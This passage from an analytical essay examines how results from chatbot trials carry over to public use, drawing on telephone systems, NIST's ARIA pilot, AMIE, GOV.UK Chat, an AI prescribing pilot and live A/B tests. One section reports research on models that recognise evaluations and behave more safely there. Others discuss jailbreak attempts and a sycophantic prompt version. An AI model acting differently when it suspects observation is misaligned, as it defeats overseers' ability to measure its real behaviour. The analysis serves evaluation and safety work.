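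Panel conditioning would also affect standing groups, but in a group of thousands, researchers could more easily replace some members regularly and compare the rest with newcomers.

Money is another difficulty. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 whose answers they used. Paying 2,000 people £10 an hour to use a chatbot for 15 minutes a day over four weeks would cost £140,000, before any other expenses. FRAME intends to charge organisations that want a system tested. Sponsors could choose the questions, while university policy would govern the methods, analysis and publication. This protects the answers from sponsors' influence better than it protects the choice of questions, since a sponsor is unlikely to pay to study a harm it would rather not know about.

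Even thousands of participants are too few for rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares harmed in each. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 without a chatbot and two in 1,000 with it, each group needs about 23,500 people. With 2,000 per group, a trial could reliably detect only a roughly sixfold increase. A doubling would be a serious matter for a product with millions of users, and a trial of the size FRAME has in mind would probably miss it.

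### Payment, exclusions and short trials

Participants in these studies usually have less at stake than real users. An Oxford participant who chose self-care for a fictional brain haemorrhage faced no medical consequences. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up illness. It is hard to guess which way this skews the results. A sick person has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or in pain. Participants were given written descriptions of their symptoms, while patients have to notice and describe their own. In studies of telephone systems, paid callers and real callers have behaved differently.

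Bean and colleagues used invented cases to protect participants, and they suggest testing a system under more realistic conditions once it does well on these cases. That order is sensible, and the models they tested would not have done well enough on the invented cases to move on.

Controlled studies often leave out the people most likely to come to harm. The AMIE study, for example, excluded anyone who needed emergency care. Such exclusions protect people during a trial, but they can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's eventual users are vulnerable and encounter serious failures ten times as often as everyone else. If a trial excluded them, the true overall rate of serious failures would be 45% higher than the measured rate, and about a third of those failures would happen to the excluded group.

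Schwartz and Waters believe that severe emotional dependence on a chatbot cannot ethically be studied directly, so they propose substitute scenarios that reproduce the mechanism under safer conditions. They warn that unvalidated substitutes are misleading, but validating one requires data on people who are severely dependent. Researchers would have to find people who became dependent in ordinary use and see whether they respond to the scenario differently from other users.

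As the Therabot trial shows, researchers can admit people with an illness, watch them closely and intervene when necessary. They can also measure mild dependence as it arises, as Fang and colleagues did, and end a person's participation if it passes a preset limit. But they can't ethically let harm continue just to see how bad it gets, so trials will tend to underestimate the worst outcomes.

Four weeks is also a short time to become dependent on anything. If half of the people who will eventually be harmed show it within six months, and new cases appear at a steady rate among those still unaffected, a four-week trial would catch about 10% of them. Extending the trial to six months would catch half, but more participants would drop out, and the developer might have replaced the model by the end.

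## The same system tested on different groups

Even a large trial covers only some of what will happen in public, so a developer has to predict the rest from how earlier users fared with the system. The accuracy of that prediction depends on transfer, meaning how well results from one group hold for another. To measure transfer, researchers give the same version of a system to two groups and apply the same measure to both. This happens less often than one might expect because developers usually repair a system between stages, and then nobody can tell whether the repair or the new users changed the results.

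The most direct comparisons come from telephone services of the 2000s. Their technology is obsolete, but paid volunteers probably still differ from callers who need a bus.

### Students and bus passengers

In 2005, Carnegie Mellon University started a computerised service called Let's Go, which answered the Pittsburgh bus company's information line when no staff were on duty. It asked callers where they were, where they wanted to go and when, then looked up a bus. Ai, Raux and colleagues compared people who rang the service to find a bus with people they had recruited to ring it (*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, 2007).

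The recruits were 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh. Each came to a laboratory, practised for two minutes, and then called from a landline about three journeys shown on maps. Ai and colleagues copied this arrangement from 15 earlier studies, most of which had tested students or co-workers in a quiet room. Only one had hired a market research company to find likely users. For the other group, Ai and colleagues used all the calls from the public on four days. The same version of Let's Go answered both groups, in 102 dialogues with recruits and 200 with the public.

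The recruits completed 80.7% of their dialogues and the public 67%. With samples of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 percentage points, and that range could be slightly wider because most recruits supplied more than one dialogue. One of the three laboratory journeys required a change of buses, which the system couldn't handle, so the recruits had a harder task than many passengers and the figures may understate the gap. A dialogue counted as complete if the system gathered enough details to search for a bus and reported a result, so neither figure shows how often the result was right.

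The recruits used more words, stayed on the line longer and answered more yes-or-no questions than the public, who interrupted more, pressed more telephone keys and asked for help more often. When the system invited callers to speak, 20% of the public's first responses contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the recruits'. Many passengers began with a route number, because they knew which bus they wanted and needed only the time, while recruits tended to begin with a place from their map. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruits were more patient and tried harder, and that some passengers were calling from the street and worried about missing a bus.

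These differences affect design as well as measurement. Passengers who ask for help and then interrupt the message need a short one, while recruits who listen patiently could benefit from a longer one. A developer who refined the message by testing it on recruits might therefore have made the service worse for passengers.

However, the two groups gave the system details of their journeys about equally often, and the system asked for and confirmed details about equally often with both. A laboratory test could probably have shown whether Let's Go asked sensible questions, but not how well it handled traffic noise and impatient callers.

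Paid users also have little reason to object to a wrong answer. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two conversations in which a user asks a restaurant service for Eritrean food and the system asks them to confirm that any kind of food will do. The paid user says yes, while the real user objects, repeats the request and explains that the food is similar to Ethiopian. The conversations are identical until the user's reply, so they work better as an illustration than as evidence. Still, a tester who counted completed conversations might record the paid user's as a success.

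### The system that lost its lead

Three years later, four teams each supplied a system for the Let's Go bus information line as part of a contest. Black, Burger and colleagues, in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, tested the systems in two stages. The first callers were mostly speech researchers from around the world, who followed eight set scenarios and called each system twice. Most of them didn't know Pittsburgh. The organisers then opened three of the systems to the public in July and August 2010, switching between them every two days. A call counted as successful if the system gave a suitable bus or correctly said there was none.

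| System | Successful calls, researchers | Successful calls, public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 2, which a single student wrote for a class, is missing because the organisers withdrew it after the first stage. Some calls to it had failed to connect, and only about 38% of its 61 calls succeeded. Nobody knows how it would have done with the public, but withdrawing it was sensible because connection failures are likely to happen whoever is calling. A small test with unrepresentative people can still reveal this kind of fault.

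The first stage was much less useful for choosing the best system. System 3 led by 15 points among researchers but finished seven points behind System 4 with the public. Both gaps are somewhat larger than chance would easily explain. The seven-point gap depends partly on which calls are counted, since Black and colleagues left out calls in which the caller said nothing. If those calls count as failures, System 4's lead shrinks to about three points, which could be chance, but System 3's large lead still disappears.

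Speech recognition explains much of the difference. Systems 3 and 4 both misrecognised about 28% of researchers' words, but with the public the figure rose to 36% for System 4 and 43% for System 3. System 4 asked for one detail at a time, and public callers' replies averaged 1.6 words, which made them relatively easy to recognise. System 3 directed callers less and seldom confirmed what callers had said, which made it the fastest of the three, at 80 seconds a call compared with 126 for System 4. Black and colleagues think that researchers' speech may have depended less on how a system asked its questions. If so, System 3's freer style did little harm in the test with researchers but a lot in the test with the public.

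The first test gave no sign of System 3's most common failure with the public. The system told researchers in 11 of 75 calls that there was no suitable bus or that it didn't cover the route, and it was right every time. It told the public the same in about 129 of 430 calls and was wrong in about 77 of them, or 18% of all calls. By the rule of three, 75 calls without this error give an upper bound of 4% on the error rate, or 8% if each researcher's two calls count as one. Both bounds apply only to callers like those in the test.

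Subtracting a fixed amount from every laboratory result would not have corrected for this, because the drops varied too much. They were 5, 25 and 3 points, and only the drop of 25 is clearly more than chance. A prediction for System 3 based on the changes in Systems 1 and 4 would have been a success rate of about 85%, which is 20 points too high.

Rankings do sometimes stay the same across tests. In *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022), paid raters first judged single replies from 33 chatbots. The organisers then recruited unpaid users through Facebook advertisements to chat with 11 systems, and paid raters judged the conversations. The same two systems, both from one team, came top in both tests. The live test also separated the systems more clearly. The top 11 single-reply scores were within 0.08 points of each other on a five-point scale,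 while the 11 live scores spanned 0.55 points. However, paid raters scored both tests, so this result doesn't show that users would have agreed with them.

In the first Alexa Prize, employees and the public also ranked the bots in nearly the same order. With 15 bots of varying quality, a few differences in rank hardly affect the overall agreement. A developer choosing between two good versions is more like the contest organisers comparing Systems 3 and 4, where swapping the two ranks reverses the result.

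### NIST's three tests

An equally direct comparison is hard to find for a current chatbot. People usually type to these systems, which avoids the speech recogniser that caused so much trouble for System 3. But they can still leave out information the system needs, as participants in the Oxford study did when describing their symptoms.

NIST ran a pilot to put the same applications through several kinds of test. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. A television chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), testing with scripted prompts is meant to confirm that an application can do what its developer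 claims, red teaming to put it under stress, and "field testing", here with recruited users, to examine how people engage with it in regular use.

The pilot report from NIST gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Recruited users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
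| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

The table shows that the three tests' scores fall in a different order for different applications. The scripted prompts gave the meal planner its highest score and the recruited users gave it its lowest, while the reverse was true for the television chatbot. A developer who ran only the scripted test could not have known whether the other two would give higher or lower scores. NIST warns that scores for different applications are not comparable because each application had a different task, so the table doesn't show that the meal planner is riskier than the travel planner.

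The scripts were very short, which is probably part of the reason. The meal planner got eight prompts, all about burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One mentioned a nut allergy, another mentioned coeliac disease, and a third asked for raw meat ("the more raw, the better"). The television chatbot got three prompts, all about the series *Friends*. Recruited users chose their own programmes and talked about their own diets, and many of them presumably had no dangerous allergy. With so few prompts, one or two bad replies can also change a score a lot.

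Scores for the scripted prompts came only from annotators, while scores for the other two tests combined annotators' labels with testers' answers to a questionnaire. The recruited users gave the television chatbot 0 for spoilers, meaning no risk, but its overall score with them was high because they gave it 5 out of 10 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction. NIST was measuring whether applications were valid and reliable, so a chatbot that avoids spoilers by saying very little can get a high risk score.

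A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered in all three tests. The television chatbot then averages 2.3 with scripted prompts, 3.7 in red teaming and 2.9 with recruited users, so the test with recruited users no longer produces the highest score. The meal planner's averages, in the same order, are 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8. Scripted prompts still produce the meal planner's highest score and the television chatbot's lowest, so differences between the questionnaires don't explain that part of the result.

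The annotators were often unsure whether an application had broken its rules, either by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. When NIST asked them, 185 of 741 answers were yes, 445 were no and 111 were "unable to determine". The share of yes answers would be 25% if none of those 111 were violations and 40% if all of them were. NIST published the scores without margins of error and says it is still working on how to include the uncertainty, so differences of half a point in the table mean very little.

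NIST ran this pilot mainly to try out the method. The results are stronger evidence that one kind of test can't replace another than they are about any of the three applications. The recruited users also followed set scenarios, so the pilot doesn't show how results might differ for people using the applications for their own needs.

### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's medical chatbot AMIE has taken that step, at least under supervision. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes an early study with 20 primary care doctors and 20 patient-actors, half of each group from India and half from Canada. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners who had played patients in exams. They described invented cases by text chat to both AMIE and a doctor, without knowing which was which. The published version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial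 intelligence*, covers 159 cases. AMIE did better than the doctors on 30 of the 32 measures that specialist physicians rated and on 25 of the 26 that the actors rated.

Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, repeated the exercise with a version that could also interpret skin photographs, ECGs and medical documents. They used 25 actors and 105 cases, and 18 specialists assessed the work afterwards. AMIE did better than the doctors on 29 of 32 general measures. Nobody in these studies was relying on the advice, so a wrong diagnosis could do no harm.

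The clinic in Boston needed live supervision because its patients were ill. Brodeur and colleagues also designed the study to pause recruitment after the first ten patients until hospital staff had read the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working. They then resumed without making any changes.

Brodeur and colleagues list three occasions on which a supervisor spoke to the patient about the content of a chat, while Live Well News gave a maximum of six. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. A patient alone at home wouldn't get the first two kinds of help.

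The results changed in three ways between the actors and the patients.

Patients rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and the gap was most consistent on trust. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private medical information at stake, so a study with actors probably couldn't have measured this properly. Most patients were still willing to use AMIE again.

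By contrast, physicians who read the transcripts rated the conversations higher than physicians had in the earlier study. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients, but the evidence is weak because the clinic used a newer model. The disagreement between physicians and patients seems more informative. Physicians gave higher marks than patients on all four questions that both groups answered, such as whether AMIE showed empathy. A developer who had asked only physicians would have concluded that AMIE did better in the clinic than in simulation, but the patients' ratings alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

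AMIE's lead over doctors also disappeared. Assessors who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, and they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This doesn't mean that AMIE got worse, because the doctors had more information in the clinic. They could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many had also read AMIE's conversation, whereas doctors in the first study with actors could only type. Without an examination or access to the records, AMIE still included the final diagnosis in its list of suggestions for 90% of the patients. The simulation had underestimated the doctors, which matters just as much to a hospital deciding whether the chatbot would improve on its existing care.

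These results don't cleanly measure transfer. The clinic system was based on the design that Saab and colleagues had tested, but it used a later model and new instructions. Halfway through the study, the team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected this to have little effect on quality. Strictly speaking, though, the study tested two versions on 50 patients each, so the upper bound on the share of chats needing to be stopped is about 6% for each version rather than 3% for a single version.

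The patients who took part also differed from the clinic's usual patients. They needed a laptop or desktop computer so a supervisor could watch the screen. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent-care visits. Of the 114 who began a session, 12 didn't finish because of technical problems or departures from the protocol.

Two more patients had to leave because of what they told AMIE. Staff had screened everyone for the study's exclusions, but one chat was about a pregnancy and another about a mental-health problem. In both cases, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit given in the medical record. Tests with actors wouldn't have revealed this, because an actor sticks to the assigned case. Developers also can't rely on asking people beforehand what they want to talk about to keep a system away from a subject.

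Brodeur and colleagues add that patients who knew a doctor was watching were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with something they had read online, and that such challenges can lead a language model to give unsafe answers.

The next stage should allow a better comparison because it includes a control group, which the clinic study lacked. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a randomised trial with the American healthcare company Included Health, which will compare AI with standard practice for patients across the country. Google has since launched the trial, and it still describes AMIE as a research system.

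### Models that recognise a test

In the telephone studies, people behaved differently in tests than in real use, but the system did not, because it could not tell a researcher from a passenger. A current language model can sometimes recognise a test from signs such as exam-style questions, multiple-choice answers and far-fetched scenarios, and it may then behave differently. Test results may therefore not carry over to real use, even if the two groups of users are alike.

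Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) review the recent evidence in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening this recognition, though the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. Several studies associate recognition with safer behaviour, but another 2026 study found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. The overall effect on safety tests is therefore uncertain, but any effect is more likely to make models look too safe than too dangerous.

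Measuring recognition is also difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after a conversation, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 45.5%. Yet unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that the newer version recognised fewer tests.

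Donnelly and colleagues instead tried to detect when a model recognised a test from its internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of techniques could predict the symbol before it appeared. None did so reliably, even though this model recognised tests by fairly obvious signs. For now, a developer can't just discard the conversations in which a model recognised the test and calculate the failure rate from the rest.

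### When people type the messages

Most of this research uses prompts that researchers wrote as tests. Messages from people look somewhat more like ordinary use. On a well-known set of exam questions, 34.5% of the original Qwen model's responses included a remark that it seemed to be answering a test question, compared with only 7.5% on WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations.

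The model can still suspect a test when the messages are real, though. It remarked that someone might be evaluating it in 9.5% of the WildChat cases, compared with 7.5% for StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests written to test safeguards. One reason may be that WildChat's users were anonymous and some were trying to get round the safeguards, which looks much like a test. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test may therefore also be more careful with some members of the public.

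What matters for transfer is how much the share of suspected tests differs between stages. Suppose a model fails seriously in a share a of conversations when it suspects a test and a share b when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in a share s of conversations. The overall failure rate is

s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects a test (a) and 1% when it doesn't (b). If it suspects a test in 10% of public conversations, the public failure rate is 0.91%. In a scripted test where it is suspicious 90% of the time, the measured rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the public rate. On a panel where it is suspicious 40% of the time, the measured rate is 0.64%, which is still too low but much closer. Recruiting more people doesn't close the gap, just as it doesn't correct for a panel that asks the wrong mix of questions.

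These numbers are invented, and there seems to be little evidence on how often models classify chats with a panel or recruited users as tests. The rate probably depends on what those people write. Red teamers send messages that resemble safety tests, and people who copy a set task into the chat may send something close to a scripted prompt. The patients in Boston were describing their own illnesses, so their messages to AMIE probably contained fewer signs of a test than an actor's would.

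Developers can reduce the problem by letting people use their own words and giving the model the same instructions and tools it will have in public. Telling the model "you are taking part in a safety trial" would be an obvious mistake. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, telling their specially trained model that it was under evaluation raised the share of WildChat answers with the symbol from 15% to 62%. Less obvious signs, such as made-up customer accounts or an empty calendar, may have a similar effect.

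A system may fail more often after release than in a trial because the model was reacting to the trial or because the public asks harder questions. To find out which, the developer can take messages the public has sent, with permission and without personal details, and run them in both the trial's technical setting and the public one. Since the messages are the same, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the setting. If there is no difference, the change in users is the more likely explanation. The comparison has to use single replies, because a person's next message depends on the reply before it.

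## Observation of systems in real use

Developers can only collect messages from the public once people are using a system for their own needs. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, provides an example of this evidence because its team published figures while taking it from a prototype to the public. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services, using only guidance from the government's website.

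### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to launch

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the GOV.UK Chat team built its first prototype in July 2023. The team tested it in phases of about two weeks and reviewed the data after each one before deciding what to do next. After three internal phases and good results with a dozen users, the team invited 1,000 more.

| Stage | Period | Users | Evidence |
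| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal phases | 2023 | Government staff | Expert ratings, red teaming |
| Small test | 2023 | About 12 | User tests |
| Invited pilot | Late 2023 | 1,000 invited | 157 survey answers, expert ratings |
| Web pilot | From November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 questions |
| App pilot | 2025 | 641 | 2,670 questions |
| Launch without publicity | March to May 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 questions |

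The chatbot changed a lot between these stages. The invited pilot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the web pilot used GPT-4o, accepted only business questions, and drew its users from a waiting list that people joined through a link on selected business pages. By the app pilot, the team had switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing the stages therefore shows how the product developed, but can't measure how well results from one stage carry over to the next.

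Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the methods used in the web and app pilots. In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 answers from 419 conversations. The team also analysed 576 survey responses and the paths of 4,764 visits. Ninety-nine people did five timed tasks each, and 15 kept a diary for a week. The timed tasks were a small controlled test inside the pilot. They can show whether people found the right information, which is hard to tell from users' questions alone. In the app pilot, reviewers read the answers to 1,338 questions, about half of all those asked.

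In 2023 the team had no comparison between the chatbot and ordinary search. Later research found that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the website and about as good as the site's search function, according to the public record of the tool from DSIT, the British technology ministry. Users also found it a better starting point for exploring a subject. This benefit is more modest than readers might infer from the satisfaction figures alone.

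### Accuracy, unanswered questions and trust

Accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than false, so the remaining 10% were not all serious failures. But an answer that explains a benefit correctly and leaves out the deadline could still cost somebody money, so the developer also needs to grade inaccurate answers by how much harm they could do.

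Accuracy can also rise because a chatbot answers fewer questions. In the web pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how users had phrased their questions. The team then had it ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, 1,000 such questions produce 792 accurate answers and 88 inaccurate ones, and 120 questions go unanswered. A version that answered 60% of questions and got 95% of those right would have higher accuracy but give 570 accurate answers.

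Users' opinions hardly changed as accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. In the 2023 survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app survey, the figures were 73% and 64%. The app survey had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and it could have missed a real improvement. Users may also not easily notice the difference in accuracy, because an incomplete reply reads just as well as a complete one.

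The Government Digital Service reported that some users in the invited pilot underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. A panel of staff would have been unlikely to reveal this, since staff know how such systems fail. The problem may grow as accuracy improves, because someone who has had 20 correct answers has less reason to check the next one.

The GOV.UK app now introduces its chatbot with three screens that explain what it covers, that users should check answers against the linked sources, and how the government uses the conversations, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). To find out whether the advice to check answers works, the team could measure how often people open the links, especially when the answer is wrong.

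### The 508 jailbreak attempts

During the web and app pilots, people made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. The team says its safeguards stopped all of them. If so, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate.

The 508 attempts are not a random sample of those the chatbot will face, so that bound may not hold. One person may have made 20 of them with small changes to the same trick. The pilots also ran two versions of the system, so the results combine evidence about both. The people who try hardest may wait until a system is public and well known, when an embarrassing reply would attract more attention.

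The count also depends on how the team recognised attempts. If the safeguards identified most of them, an attempt that got past the safeguards might not be among the 508. If ten more attempts had succeeded unnoticed, the success rate would be 10 in 518, or 1.9%, which is three times the upper bound.

Reading conversations by hand helps, but reviewers in the web pilot scored under 5% of the questions and answers. If ten of the 23,838 questions were successful attempts and the reviewers chose their sample at random, they had a 37% chance of reading at least one. The reviewers in the app pilot read a much larger share, so they were more likely to catch a successful attempt.

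The chatbot also went through security tests, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute. DSIT reports that it was resilient overall in these tests, though the testers warned that nobody could guarantee to stop every jailbreak. Together, the expert attacks and 508 real ones are good evidence that casual attempts rarely work, but they aren't enough to estimate how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

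### After the launch

The team opened GOV.UK Chat to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026 and did not publicise it until 14 May. Hargrove (2026) reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that performance in those seven weeks stayed at the level of the recent pilot, but gives no separate accuracy figure. This is one of the few published reports that a chatbot did as well with the public as in its last trial.

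Volunteers in the app pilot asked an average of 4.2 questions each, compared with about 1.9 for members of the public. Many members of the public had less time to ask questions because they joined partway through the seven weeks, but the volunteers were probably also more curious.

The users were also a selected group. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May and that they had to opt in to the chatbot. The 7,800 people who had used it were therefore about 1.4% of the app's users. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* notes that the app needs a fairly modern phone and has faults that affect people who navigate with an external keyboard. People with old phones or disabilities may need government help more than the average user does, but the logs contain few of their questions.

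In August 2026, the team still called GOV.UK Chat experimental and offered it only in the app. The team planned to start testing ways to offer it across the GOV.UK website later that year. That would be another large change in who uses the chatbot, so the accuracy measured in the app may not hold there. Automated monitoring checks live conversations and flags possible problems for people to review.

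### Loosening supervision in steps

A developer can also add users while reducing how much of the system's work people check. On 5 October 2026, the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photographs of their face and fill in a medical questionnaire. The app is therefore more like a form than a chatbot, but the same supervision schedule could work for either.

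Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check only a weekly sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

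The table shows what these reviews could detect if each patient receives one prescription and the reviewing physician recognises every dangerous error. The last row assumes that the AI writes another 12,000 prescriptions and that physicians check 10% of them.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after no errors |
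| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,700 | Almost 100% | 82% | 0.18% |

The first 500 reviews are enough to find a common error but would probably miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. Such an error would affect about 12 people in the next 12,000 prescriptions, and the physicians would see about one of those cases. If the checks are monthly, they might see it as late as a month after the patient began treatment.

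This level of risk seems tolerable because the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and eight topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same schedule of checks would be much too weak for a drug that can be fatal.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Results from the first 100 patients can reveal a large drop in performance in real use, but not a small one. If physicians agree with 96 of the 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The same agreement rate after 500 patients would narrow the range to about 94% to 97%.

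Physicians may also be more likely to choose a treatment if the AI has already chosen it. To check this, the company could ask a physician to choose treatments for some patients without seeing the AI's choices, then compare the two. A physician who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI saw will still miss anything the patient left out. For example, pregnancy rules a patient out of the pilot, but if she doesn't mention it, neither the AI nor the physician can detect it from photographs of her face.

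Follow-up can catch some of these cases. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. The company must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. These reports may reveal more about safety than the prescription reviews, because they show what happened to the patient's skin.

According to press accounts, the number of patients determines when supervision of Nolla loosens. That number alone is a poor criterion, because an AI that made ten dangerous errors in its first 100 prescriptions would still meet a threshold of 100. HealthDay reports a stricter rule for two other AI pilots in Utah, one for physiotherapy and one for prescription refills, which need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

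Physicians will also review cases that the AI refers to them because it is uncertain. This uses their time efficiently, but it can't replace the random sample, because the AI won't refer cases where it is confident but wrong. The sample also has to be large enough to be useful. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that British officials checked just 0.3% of the AI summaries of asylum cases produced between April and July, and found higher error rates than in the pilot. The source is a campaign group and the tool isn't a chatbot, but the case shows why a good pilot result is a weak reason to stop checking.

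### Comparing versions on live users

Once a system has many users, the developer can give different versions to randomly chosen groups at the same time. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company Slingshot AI does this with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. A group of AI agents reads Ash's recent conversations, looks for patterns and rewrites the instructions for how it talks. Clinical experts review every proposed version before any user sees it. Up to three new versions then run alongside the current one for about 48 hours.

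The company first rules out any version that does worse on sycophancy or on safety violations, such as unsafe advice about suicide. It then promotes the remaining version with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the day after. The company keeps the current version unless another does better. Separate monitoring runs during the test and automatically rolls back a version if it handles crises worse or causes more problems.

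In the fourth of eight rounds, a version with shorter replies was sycophantic in 13.78% of its messages, compared with 2.72% for the current version. The company rejected it, even though its retention was acceptable. The check caught the problem, but only after users had talked with the sycophantic version. Clinicians had reviewed its instructions beforehand and approved them, probably because it is hard to predict from a page of instructions how a model will behave in thousands of conversations. Replaying old messages, as OpenAI does, might have caught the problem before any users saw it.

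Live comparisons are less useful for rare failures. The current version had safety violations in 0.018% of its messages. At that rate, a new version that produced 20,000 messages in 48 hours would have three or four violations. A version with twice the rate would have about seven, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The company could run each test for longer, but that would expose more people to any version that was worse.

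Over the eight rounds, the measured retention gains add up to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues reduce this to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%, because choosing the highest score also favors lucky results. This correction makes the result much more credible, though only two of the rounds were convincing on their own.

Retention is a doubtful measure for a mental-health product. Users may return because Ash helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and those who feel better may stop using it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retention is a stand-in for outcomes that are slow and expensive to measure, but they defend it by pointing out that heavier users of Ash improve more on a depression questionnaire. That association doesn't prove that more use is better, because people who are improving may simply keep using it.

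The company also keeps no users on the original version, because its policy forbids leaving people on instructions it strongly believes are worse. This is understandable, but it makes gradual harm hard to see. Suppose each of the seven promoted versions made dependence 5% more common than the last. A 48-hour test would not detect so small an increase, but after seven promotions dependence would be about 41% more common. Sycophancy, which the company measures in every round, stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%, so this kind of drift is mainly a concern for harms the company doesn't measure.

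### Release to approved partners

Developers sometimes choose a system's next users based on trust. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to approved partners before releasing it more widely. It limited the release at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Releasing a model to partners is a good way to find technical faults while limiting the damage from misuse. Partners use the model for their own work, so this is field deployment, and they often have staff who can describe a fault precisely. The developer knows who they are and can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

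A release limited to selected partners provides little evidence about how often the public will misuse the model, because the selection is meant to exclude people likely to do so. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious crime. A public release to ten million people would include about 1,000 such users, while a release to 5,000 carefully chosen employees of partner companies might well include none. Six months without incident among partners would then provide almost no evidence about those 1,000 people, and the developer would have to rely on red teaming to find out what they could do.

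### What logs miss

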